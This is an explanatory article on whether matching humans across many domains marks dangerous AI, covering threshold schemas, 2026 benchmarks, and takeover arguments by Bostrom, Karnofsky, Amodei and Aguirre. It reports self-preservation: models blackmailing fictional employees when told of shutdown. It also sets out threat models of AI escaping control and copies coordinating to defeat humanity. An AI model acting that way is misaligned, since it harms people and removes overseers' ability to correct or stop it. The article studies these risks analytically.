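# Human-level ability across many domains as a threshold for dangerous AI

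## What it means to match humans in enough areas

An artificial intelligence (AI) system crosses a breadth threshold when it reaches a stated human standard in a stated number of areas at once. Some writers on AI safety propose using such a threshold to mark when a system becomes dangerous. Computers have beaten the best human players at chess since the 1990s and at Go since 2016, and few people outside those games felt threatened. Those who propose a breadth threshold worry about a single system that could write software, plan a long project and persuade people to help with it.

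A domain is an area of ability that testers examine separately, such as mathematics, long-term memory or persuasion. They usually do this with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The human standard is the person or group they compare the system with, which may be a typical adult, a skilled professional or the best expert. The choice of standard alone can greatly change the threshold, because most adults can do some arithmetic but very few can do research mathematics.

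### Breadth and depth

Depth is how well a system does in a single domain. Breadth, which the literature usually calls generality, is how many different kinds of task it can do. Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind based their 2023 "Levels of AGI" scheme on this distinction. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definition of generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target performance threshold. This definition depends on depth, because we have to decide how well a system must do a task before we can count the tasks it can do. A system that looks broad compared with a typical adult may therefore look narrow compared with professionals.

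Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) sets out the percentile cut-offs in the DeepMind scheme. A "competent" general system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "expert" one at the 90th, a "virtuoso" at the 99th, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everybody. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's top Go players, ranks as a narrow virtuoso. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the scheme has only two degrees of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, reports that they propose five, which rise with the number and variety of tasks a system masters.

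Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, though published definitions differ on which people and which tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people across most or all of those tasks, though some bills set a lower threshold. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues against building either and describes superintelligent systems that might run hundreds of times faster than people and supplant whole companies or nations. Aguirre also makes autonomy, meaning independence of action, a condition of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the DeepMind scheme instead grades autonomy on a separate scale. A threshold based on breadth excludes autonomy unless it is listed as a domain.

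AI systems rarely perform equally well in every domain. Researchers call a system's profile jagged when it scores far above the human standard in some domains and below it in others. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) found that the models of its time had jagged profiles, with proficiency in domains that depend on knowledge but critical deficits in storing long-term memories. If a system performed equally well in every domain, a test in one would show its level in the rest, and a threshold based on many domains would add nothing to that test.

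### The threshold as a schema

Every breadth threshold has the same form. Let s_i be a system's score in domain i, and let H_i be the human standard's score in that domain. The system crosses the threshold when s_i ≥ H_i in at least k of the n domains.

Suppose a system is at the 99th percentile of adults in mathematics, the 97th in programming, the 80th in persuasion, the 60th in planning, the 30th in long-term memory and the 5th in robot control. The first row of the table gives a threshold that this system crosses. Each later row changes that threshold in one respect, to show the choices involved in setting it.

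| Change | H | k | n | Domains reached | Crosses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Median adult | 4 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| Higher standard | 90th percentile | 4 | 6 | 2 | No |
| More domains required | Median adult | 5 | 6 | 4 | No |
| Planning dropped from the list | Median adult | 4 | 5 | 3 | No |
| Driving (20th percentile) in place of planning | Median adult | 4 | 6 | 3 | No |

Every row describes the same system, and any one of the changes reverses the result. Whoever sets a threshold therefore has to justify four choices: H, k, n and the list of domains. Changing n always changes the list, but the list can also change while n stays the same, as the last row shows.

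Adding domains to the list can make the threshold easier or harder to reach, depending on the rule. If a system must match humans in at least four domains (k = 4), extra domains can only help it qualify. For example, splitting mathematics into algebra, geometry and number theory gives a system that is strong in mathematics two more passes. If the system must match humans in every domain (k = n), each added domain is another chance to fail.

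Published proposals often take that strict form. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties and describe some possible profiles of a system. In one, the system scores above the median of a human sample in all ten faculties, which in the schema is H = median and k = n = 10. In another, it reaches the 99th percentile in all ten. They write that a system below the median in even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world work. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) has a more formal version, in which an agent reaches a level only if it clears a set score in every family of tests. Each family can have its own cut-off, and the agent's result in a family is its worst result on any set of tests in that family.

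"At the same time" means that all the areas counted must be ones where a single version of one system, with one set of tools, matches humans. Combining the best mathematics result from one company's model with the best persuasion result from another's would describe the industry as a whole, and the combined count could pass the threshold even if no existing system does.

### Mathematics and robot control in late 2026

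Two results from November 2026 show how widely AI ability can vary between areas. The first came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* quotes him as writing that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the result. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right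 statement, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Five days later the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, controlled a simulated humanoid robot. The robot had 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. The test included ten household and light industrial tasks. Models got five practice episodes for each task, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. They could keep only the notes and code they had written during practice. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 came next with 43.

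The Riemann proof alone would place AI beyond every living expert, while the robot test would suggest that most adults are better at housework. None of the nine models tested got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. The results came from different systems. The leading robot controller was OpenAI's, and the proof came from Claude, in a version that the newspaper account does not specify. The two results show the extremes of what AI could do that month, but a breadth threshold would need both measurements on the same model.

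The figure of 61 averages very uneven results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at walking to a goal, playing a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part on a conveyor, but never at laundry. It succeeded in 21 of 50 attempts at the other five tasks. Results were similarly uneven on RoboDojo, a 42-task robot benchmark on which the earlier GPT-6 Astra briefly ranked first. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* found that GPT-6 Astra did badly on tasks that required precise movement and very well on those that required what the article calls book smarts, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest number. With a couple more precision tasks, another model might have ranked first.

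The leading models ranked in a different order on a third robot test, Robots' Last Exam. It tests whole jobs, such as preparing a drink in a café, where an early mistake can make every later step fail. Using free-floating grippers instead of a robot body, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five of 16 jobs and GPT-6.2 Astra finished one, according to Báo Mới's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a Vietnamese report on the results. With a simulated robot body, none of the nine models finished any. Even "robot control" is therefore too broad to list as a domain without specifying which tasks it includes.

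Mathematics can also be divided into separate abilities. Mathematicians prove statements, but they also do what they call theory building, which means developing the concepts that explain why the statements hold. According to the Hindustan Times article, nobody yet knows whether AI can do this. Claude's own explanation of the Riemann proof ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and Alpöge judged it unreadable and did not release it. A list that treats mathematics as one domain would record a clear pass, though theory building, if listed separately, would for now be an open question.

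### Which humans, at what, with what tools

Aguirre objects to the term "human-level" because it doesn't specify which humans or which capabilities. Sources differ on which people to compare against. The DeepMind levels use skilled adults, while Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system could outscore most of that sample in mathematics and still do worse than most people who do mathematics for a living.

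The same model can fall above or below a human-level threshold depending on the tools it has. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, with the benchmark's standard software. It scored 99.9% with a more elaborate set of tools, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Laurente-Ticong, in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, describes an experiment in which Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. It succeeded in five of ten attempts with the original control software and in all ten with a modified version, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to four. Anthropic likewise found that models mostly fail when they must control a robot's joints directly but can complete real tasks when they supervise an already trained controller.

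Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because that is the form people will encounter. They concede that this resembles calling a person more intelligent for owning a calculator, so they would give the human comparison group the same instructions and access to tools. Testing the whole system seems right for a threshold about danger, because a model with good tools can cause harm that the model alone could not. However, a result can become outdated when someone writes better software around an unchanged model.

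The dispute over the phrase became public in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the model might come to mark the arrival of AGI and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). He left readers to decide for themselves, but added, "I think we're there" (The Next Web, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, 2026). This was his personal view, and Android Authority noted that OpenAI did not officially call the model AGI.

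Whether Brockman was right depends on the definition, and OpenAI has had more than one. The Next Web reports OpenAI's definition as systems generally smarter than humans. Forlini recalls an earlier version that required a system to do all economically valuable work at least as well as people. People earn wages by washing dishes and laundry, and GPT-6 Astra later scored 46.1 out of 100 on the humanoid test, so it is hard to see how the model could meet the earlier definition. A definition limited to cognitive work might ignore the robot, and the DeepMind scheme counts physical ability as an addition to generality but does not require it. Brockman supported his claim mainly by pointing to one skill, the model's ability to use a computer through the screen as a person would. That is a claim about depth in one domain, made by an executive of the company selling the model, and it does not specify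 k, n or the list of domains. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman said that OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would agree was AGI, but that this had not happened.

### Who would use such a threshold

Developers already act on simpler thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal policy on dangerous capabilities, has a "critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches it when it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After OpenAI determined that Astra could reach that level, it slowed the release to add safety testing, Axios reports, and limited the strongest cyber abilities to a small group of trusted testers. In the schema, the critical level is a threshold with k = n = 1 and no human standard. A developer that adopted a breadth threshold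 would have to decide which safeguards a broadly capable system needs even if it reaches no single-domain threshold.

Evaluators, whether inside or outside companies, would need the list of tasks, the comparison group and the permitted tools in writing before they start testing. Governments would use the results to decide which systems fall under a rule. According to The Next Web, the director of the US National Security Agency already does something similar, using a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models" under a voluntary scheme for government access before release. Because the process is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether breadth is a factor. Legislators have less room for secrecy when they write a threshold into a statute, because companies must be able to tell whether their systems cross it. Aguirre, for example, would impose strict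 liability (liability without proof of fault) on developers of systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, and each of those three terms would need a test.

Forecasters also need a precise definition, because a prediction that AGI will arrive by a given year can't be judged true or false until someone specifies what counts as AGI. In March 2025, Aguirre cited forecasts of a 25% chance of AGI within one to two years and a 50% chance within two to five, with the qualification "by some definition". Metaculus, the forecasting site behind those numbers, ran separate questions for "weak" and "full" AGI.

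## Setting out why broad competence could be dangerous

A breadth threshold is useful only if crossing it makes a system more dangerous, and writers on AI risk give different reasons why it would. If the danger comes from abilities far beyond any person's, the human standard (H) should be very high, and the number of domains required (k) could be small. If it comes from a huge population of AI systems with the abilities of ordinary workers, H can be much lower, but k has to be large enough to include most of what a worker does.

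### Abilities far above human

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues from a comparison between species. Humans dominate other animals because the human brain has some capabilities that other brains lack, and the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas. People might depend in the same way on a machine that surpassed them in general intelligence. Bostrom, a philosopher, lists six "cognitive superpowers" that such a machine could use to take control. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to the chapter, summarizes them:

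- intelligence amplification, to make itself more intelligent
- strategizing, to reach distant goals and overcome opposition
- social manipulation, to win support and escape human control
- hacking, to steal hardware, money and infrastructure
- technology research, to develop weapons, surveillance or space transport
- economic productivity, to earn money for the rest

An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of the world can do together. An AI system that breaks into computers better than any human hacker does not have the hacking superpower if the world's security teams, using their own AI tools, can keep it out.

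Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A small advantage in cognitive ability gave humans power over other animals.
2. A machine could gain a superpower in at least one of the six areas.
3. It could use that superpower to acquire the others.
4. It could therefore bring the world's resources, including people, under its control.

This conclusion is only about power, so Bostrom adds two theses to argue that power could lead to catastrophe. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a reconstruction of the argument, lists them separately. The orthogonality thesis is that a system's abilities are largely independent of its final goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many different final goals give a system reason to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources.

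Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, disputes the first premise in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes. Brains grew much more in size and complexity before humans appeared than in the last step to humans, and Davis points out that the earlier growth brought no comparable gain in power. A supercomputer might therefore be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse, with a much bigger brain but not much more power. The reading group raised a related doubt, that human power may come less from intelligence than from storing knowledge and passing it on. This would not make AI safer, because software is very good at passing on knowledge. Aguirre notes that a developer can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned.

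The third premise usually relies on self-improvement, in which a system good at AI research builds whatever abilities it lacks. Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that Bostrom and others rest this step on growth assumptions that they have not adequately supported. One reason for doubt is that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes this worry with a formula that economists use for production from two inputs. With equal weights, the formula is

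Y = (½L^ρ + ½C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where Y is the pace of progress, L is research labor, C is computing power, and all three start at 1. A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If ρ = −0.2 and C stays fixed, L^ρ shrinks toward zero as labor grows, and Y approaches (½)^(−5) = 32. Forethought gives the ceiling as about 30, so even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up progress about 30-fold and no more. That would still fit ten years of progress into four months.

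An AI with a single superpower would also have to survive the world's response to it. The reading group discussed a trading program that gathers trillions of dollars. One member thought it would give its owners dangerous power, while another replied that governments would close the stock markets first. The guide reports that strength in a few narrow areas could be enough to take over much of the reachable universe, but this applies to a patient, internally coordinated agent with no opponents.

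Bostrom's argument therefore supports a breadth threshold only indirectly. It suggests measuring a system against the whole of civilization, and surpassing that standard in one domain might be enough. A system that outperformed professionals at everything, but not the world's combined efforts at anything, would have no superpowers in Bostrom's sense.

### Human-level ability in large numbers

Holden Karnofsky argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that such a system could be dangerous anyway. Even AIs with roughly human abilities could defeat humanity by outnumbering it, and by "defeat" Karnofsky means that they could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument has four steps:

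1. A developer trains an AI system that can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer.
2. Training the system takes vastly more computing power than running one copy.
3. The developer can therefore use the same computing power to run hundreds of millions of copies.
4. If that many skilled workers coordinated against humanity, they could defeat it.

Karnofsky takes the numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing power such a system would need. The unit is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as an addition. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10^30 FLOP and that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP per second:

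10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

The training budget could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year. That is about 6% of the world's roughly 5 billion people of working age, and Karnofsky gives a range of 5 to 10%. The copies would outnumber the active and reserve members of the US armed forces by more than 100 to one. A copy that ran all year without a break would work more than four times the hours of a full-time employee, so the head count understates the labor available. Karnofsky expects the number to grow as the copies earn money to rent more hardware and find ways to use it more efficiently.

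Karnofsky assumed that such a system would arrive around 2036, which he chose as a fairly early date. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI at or above this level could be as little as one to two years away. Karnofsky noted that a later date would make the population larger, because developers would have more computing power. By the same reasoning, the population would be smaller if the system arrived as soon as Amodei thought possible.

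The cost of running a copy matters even more. Aguirre gives rough estimates for real models, and the table shows how many copies Karnofsky's training budget would support at each cost.

| Basis for the running cost | FLOP per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's assumption | 10^14 | 320 million |
| Meta's Llama 405B, run efficiently | 3 × 10^14 | 110 million |
| OpenAI's original GPT-4 | 3 × 10^15 | 11 million |
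| OpenAI's o3, solving hard puzzles at human speed | 10^20 | 300 |

None of these models could replace a remote worker, so a system capable of doing so might cost more to run. The o3 figure is an extreme case. It comes from a test in which the model probably spent 10^21 FLOP or more on a puzzle that a competent person solves in under two minutes. The cost of a given level of performance has also fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to *Economic impact of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. At that rate, a cost falls a thousandfold in less than three years.

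The number of copies depends just as much on the size of the training run. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough compute to run only about 200 copies of it for a year. Karnofsky's figure of hundreds of millions of copies depends on a training run 50,000 times as large.

### Counting the copies that chips can run

A better way to estimate the population is to count the hardware that companies have for running models. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) started from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's GPT-5 produced, which it estimated at about 19 trillion a day. A person thinks at roughly 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing GPT-5's daily output by a person's gives 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies between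 2.4 and 24 million workers. Epoch's combined estimate was 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

The supply of AI hardware has grown since then. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) estimated the supply of AI chips from shipments of high-bandwidth memory, a component that limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They found that memory shipped from 2025 through 2027 could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents running the most capable models of late 2026, or billions running cheaper ones. Epoch AI estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run the most capable models at once. Efficiency has also improved, as Karnofsky expected. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li found that the capacity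 to run agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold.

No single company would control all of this. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, and at that share they would have roughly 7 to 50 million agents between them. Much of that capacity would also be taken up by customers. Running one copy takes little computing power compared with training, but Epoch AI estimates that serving all of OpenAI's customers took about 44% of the company's computing power in 2025.

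A much smaller population could still have large effects. *Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers are behind recent AI progress. If a developer could assign that many human-level AI workers to the same research, progress should speed up substantially.

Karnofsky's first premise now looks weaker than the estimate of how many agents could run. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The chips for tens of millions of agents exist or are on order, but the agents cannot yet do everything a remote employee does. Testers who want to know whether Karnofsky's argument applies should therefore look first at the range of work one copy can do reliably.

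### Faster copies, and work that will not divide

Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a population that is smaller, faster and more able than Karnofsky's. Each copy would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, could use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and could work alone on a task for days or weeks. A developer could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and they could work separately or together.

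The argument is an analogy. If 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appeared somewhere in the world, any competent national security adviser would treat them as a grave threat. An AI population with the same abilities could do the same things, so governments should take it just as seriously. Amodei thinks such a population would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to.

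One million copies at 10 to 100 times human speed do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicted that by the end of 2027 a leading company would be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed, using 6% of its computing power. That is equivalent to 50 million people, the same number as in Amodei's example. These totals are well below Karnofsky's 300 million, but each copy is assumed to be far more capable.

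However, faster copies and more copies are not interchangeable. A copy that runs 50 times as fast as a person can do a year of step-by-step reasoning in about a week. Fifty copies at human speed can match that only if someone can divide the problem into 50 parts. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) points out that doubling the number of research teams need not double progress, because two teams may make the same discovery and the second is worth almost nothing. This objection is stronger against Karnofsky's population than against Amodei's, because Amodei's copies are faster and so need fewer partners.

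Copies might also fail to coordinate because they are trying to do different things. Karnofsky assumes that they share a plan against humanity, and notes only that they could communicate by ordinary means such as email. Copies of one model have the same training, but they work for different customers, with different instructions and information. A common plan requires a goal strong enough to override those instructions in many copies at once. Tests of models' abilities cannot show whether they have such goals.

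The physical world limits fast thinkers too. Suppose a project takes ten months, two of them spent waiting for deliveries, laboratory results or other people. Even infinitely fast thinking would still leave those two months, so the project could go at most five times as fast. Amodei accepts that outside response times may hold the copies back. This limit matters much less for an attack on computer networks than for building a factory.

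Lacking a body would also handicap an AI, but Karnofsky and Amodei both think this would not be decisive. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a vast number of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilization over the internet, which would alarm most governments. Amodei adds that an AI could take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars, and that people already do many things for others they have never met. If they are right, a system could be dangerous while still failing at physical tasks such as laundry. It would still depend on human workers for a long time, because people run the power stations and chip factories.

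### When a project needs every ability

None of these arguments explains why the abilities have to be in one system at the same time. A common reason is that a large project can fail at any of its steps. If a project needs n abilities, each works with probability p, and failures are independent, the chance of success is

P = p^n

If a task requires ten abilities and a system has an independent 0.9 chance of succeeding at each, its chance of completing the task is 0.35. Raising each chance to 0.99 raises the chance of completing the task to 0.90. Modest gains across many benchmarks could therefore come just before a large gain in what a system can accomplish.

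When the abilities differ, P is the product of the separate probabilities, so it can't be higher than the lowest of them. A system with nine abilities at 0.99 and one at 0.3 has a 0.27 chance of success. Raising one of the strong abilities to 1 increases this to 0.28, while doubling the weak one increases it to 0.55. If this model is right, a jagged system stays fairly harmless until its worst relevant ability improves, and the threshold should require every domain on the list (k = n).

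The rule assumes that the system has to supply every ability itself, which people rarely do. A company director who cannot write software hires programmers. *Superintelligence 8* applies the same idea to Bostrom's list. A system with extreme powers of persuasion could get human researchers to improve it. One with only ordinary social skills could hire them if it had enough money, which it might get through business or hacking. Tools can also fill gaps in ability, as the trained controller did in Anthropic's robot experiments.

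Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If a system can make r independent attempts at a step, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − p)^r. In the example, five attempts at the step that needs the weak ability raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.83, and that of the whole project from 0.27 to 0.76.

That calculation holds only if failures have little consequence and the system can recognize which attempt worked. Both conditions are usually met when the system writes software that it can test in private. They are much less likely to be met when it tries to bribe a guard, because a guard who refuses may report the attempt. Attempts by copies of one model are also not fully independent, since a mistake that comes from training will probably appear in all of them.

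Substitution therefore weakens the case for requiring every domain, but some abilities are harder to replace. To hire a chemist, a system has to recognize that it needs one, find and pay the person, and judge whether the work is good. A threshold could require planning and checking results, plus only some of the remaining domains. The schema counts all domains equally, so it would not distinguish a system that lacks chemistry from one that cannot plan.

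Critics of takeover scenarios object that specialists will beat any generalist. If talents in eight fields, including strategy, persuasion, engineering and computer security, were independent, the chance that one person ranked in the top 0.1% in all eight would be one in 10^24. Real talents are correlated, so the chance is higher, but people who reach the top of a field usually do so by specializing. On this view, the best AI in each field will also be a specialist, so a generalist that tried to seize power would face better opponents at every step.

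The comparison with people may not hold for AI, because one round of training can improve a model in many fields at once. Amodei also allows for groups of copies that developers fine-tune (train further) for particular tasks, which would combine breadth with specialization. Such a group could carry out the project even if no single copy met the standard in every field, so a strict test of one version of one model would miss the group's ability. Evaluators would have to test the group as one system if its members work together under one operator.

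### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Large numbers and wide knowledge matter less if a system only answers questions. Aguirre therefore argues that the danger comes from systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Generality includes the ability to adapt to new tasks, and intelligence means skill at cognitive work. People are effective because they combine all three, and existing software has generally lacked at least one. Aguirre argues that a system with all three at the level of top human experts could replace people entirely, and that people would not be able to control it.

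Systems with only two of the properties are easier to manage, for reasons that depend on which one is missing.

| Missing property | Example | Why people can manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | A program that beats everyone at poker | It cannot act outside its game |
| Autonomy | An expert adviser in every field | A person decides on each step and carries it out |
| High intelligence | An office agent that works like a limited temp | People can catch its mistakes and outwit it |

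Aguirre calls the alternative "Tool AI" and thinks it could be extremely capable as long as its designers keep it controllable. Its risks would resemble those of other powerful technologies, which governments already know how to regulate. Aguirre does not claim such tools would be harmless, and some dangers require only a single ability, such as skill in designing pathogens.

Lack of autonomy is probably the weakest of the three barriers. Teaching a poker program to do everything else would require a new system, but a developer can turn an expert adviser into an agent by adding software that lets it plan, use tools and act on its own answers. In his survey of AI weaknesses, Aguirre expects that kind of software to help greatly with planning. Companies have a commercial reason to add it, because an agent that must wait for approval at every step saves its users less time. An evaluator who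 tests only the adviser could therefore approve a system that becomes far more dangerous after a small change in software.

The account also doesn't specify how high the level of ability must be. Aguirre's definition of full AGI requires performance at or above the level of top experts on essentially all cognitive tasks, which no human achieves. Karnofsky's remote workers would fall well below that level. If Karnofsky is right that having many AI workers can make up for their ordinary ability, a threshold at Aguirre's level would come too late. But a threshold at Karnofsky's level would restrict systems that people could still control if coordination among copies is as hard as Trammell's argument suggests.

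### Motives and rival systems

A system that could take over the world might have no inclination to. Karnofsky sets aside the question of whether it would, and asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow humanity. Amodei discusses the question at length and rejects two simple answers: that AI systems will do only what their developers train them to do, and that training must produce systems that seek power. He considers the second a vague theoretical argument with many hidden assumptions.

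Amodei bases his own position on experiments in which models behaved badly. When researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the decision, and models from other major developers often did the same. Critics say the experiments trap the model in an artificial situation. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that nobody has noticed. The experiments show that harmful behavior is possible under pressure, but they do not measure how often a far more capable system would try something similar in real use.

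Part of this argument directly supports a threshold. Amodei expects hidden problems to be especially likely to appear when systems go from less powerful than people to more powerful, because they can then do many more things, including deceive people successfully. Good behavior below the threshold would therefore be weak evidence of good behavior above it. The motive for harm may also come from a person. Another threat Amodei lists is a population of AI workers controlled by a dictator, which would be dangerous even if the workers were perfectly obedient.

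Other AI systems might hold a dangerous one in check, as countries do with each other, but Karnofsky argues that this wouldn't help if the AIs sided with one another against people. The balance would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with humans. Amodei argues that many systems could go wrong together because developers across the industry use similar training methods and most systems may derive from a handful of base models, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in others. A few misaligned copies could also do great damage with technologies that favor the attacker, even if most AIs were helping to defend against them.

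These replies are strongest when different developers' models share the flaw. If only one developer's model goes wrong, the others could be used to defend against it, and the danger depends on how far ahead of them it is. A fixed human standard cannot measure that lead, because a system could get the same score whether it had a hundred equals or none. An evaluator would also need to know what the next-best systems can do and who controls them.

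## Sorting the dangers that need breadth from those that do not

The arguments for a breadth threshold mostly concern AI systems that act for themselves. Such a system needs many abilities because nobody else will reliably supply the ones it lacks. When a person uses AI to do harm, the person can supply the motive, the plan and the physical work. A single strong ability may then be enough for a disaster, and a threshold that requires many abilities would be reached too late.

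Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* uses biology as its main example. It argues that an expert who wants to create a new biological weapon needs only a model with strong biological abilities, and that many organizations are building such models. It makes the same point about large cyberattacks and about helping non-experts build a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material, but it accepts that loss of control, in which people can no longer stop or correct an AI system, does depend on AGI.

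The Transformer article also points to harms that have already begun. AI's skill with language has upended the job market for translators. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which flattered users to an extreme degree, may have played a role in several suicides. Because AI progress has been uneven, the article predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

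The argument is partly political. People disagree about what AGI is and many think it is far off, so those who doubt it is coming may also dismiss every catastrophic risk. A law that applied only above a breadth threshold could also lead people to dismiss risks, by suggesting that everything below the threshold is safe. However, Transformer gives no measurements of how much a model helps an attacker, and the amount of help differs between biology and computer security.

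### Biological weapons

For biological misuse, evaluators need a different comparison from the one in the schema. What matters is how much more a person can do with the system than with textbooks, search engines and colleagues. Researchers call this difference uplift. If N people would attempt an attack, and a model raises each one's chance of success from p₀ to p₁, the expected number of additional successful attacks is

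N × (p₁ − p₀)

A model that scores below the best biologists could still greatly help someone who knows much less than they do. But if a lack of materials or laboratory skill is what stops most attackers, even a model that outscores the best biologists might help them very little.

The number of abilities the model needs depends on who is using it. Transformer's expert is already trained and needs help only with the hardest scientific problems, so one very deep ability is enough. A beginner would need clear explanations, help working out why something failed, and a plan that stayed coherent for months. A model would need several abilities at once to provide all of this, though far fewer than Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties.

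There are many more beginners than experts, so a small uplift for each beginner could matter more in total. Suppose 100 experts would attempt an attack and a model raises their chance of success from 1% to 3%. That adds two expected successful attacks. If 100,000 beginners would attempt one and the model raises their chance from zero to 0.01%, it adds ten. The numbers are invented, but they show why an evaluator has to test the model with both groups.

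The model does not need goals of its own in either case. An expert adviser that never acts on its own could give all the help required, so Aguirre's combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence would miss both cases.

### Cyberattack and the Mythos model

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because the model could find and exploit flaws in software. Counting the other domains in which Mythos matched people would have added little to that decision, because a model that can break into well-protected computers is dangerous even if it lacks human-level ability elsewhere.

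Even a cyberattack has several steps. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 two months later, it said that severe harm "requires a chain of successful steps" and that its safeguards put barriers throughout the chain, according to the newsletter thezvi, in *GPT-5.6*. These included training the model itself, checking its output as it was produced, and giving some users more access than others. The argument that a project can fail at any step therefore applies to cyberattacks too, but one skilled system can often carry out every step because they all take place in software.

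Mythos does not quite fit Transformer's prediction, because it was one of the strongest general-purpose models of its time and was not mediocre outside computer security. If training usually improves many abilities together, single dangerous abilities will tend to appear in broadly capable systems. A breadth threshold might then give a useful warning even though breadth does not cause the danger, but it would give no warning about a specialized biological model.

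A threshold for a single ability still needs the right test. Skill at the command line is useful to an attacker, but a high score on a command-line benchmark does not show that a model can break into a defended network. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92% on one such benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, against 88% for Mythos. Yet thezvi judged Sol the weaker model overall, and OpenAI placed it below the critical level for cybersecurity. Part of the gap in scores came from running Sol in a mode that divides the work among subagents. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Sol scored 91.9% in that mode and 88.8% as a single model.

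### Objections to "human-level" as the line

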